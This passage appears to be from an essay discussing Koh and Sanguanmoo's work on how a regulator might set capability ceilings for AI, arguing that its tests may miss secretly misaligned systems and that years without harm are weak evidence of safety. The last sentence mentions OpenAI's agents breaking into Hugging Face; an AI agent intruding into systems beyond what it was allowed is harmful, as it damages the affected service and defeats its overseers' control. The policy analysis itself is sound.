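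The theorem does not supply the ceiling. To set it, the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous and an accurate idea of how the evidence would differ between dangerous and safe technology. If its tests catch few secretly hard systems but it believes they catch most, it will raise the ceiling too fast and the guarantee will fail. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should lie, who should set them and how to enforce them.

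They also judge that the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because stronger systems have caused no significant harm and building them has taught researchers a great deal. What researchers learned is a fair example of learning by doing. The lack of harm is weaker evidence than it appears, because years without significant harm are likely whether alignment is easy or secretly hard, and they made this judgment a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
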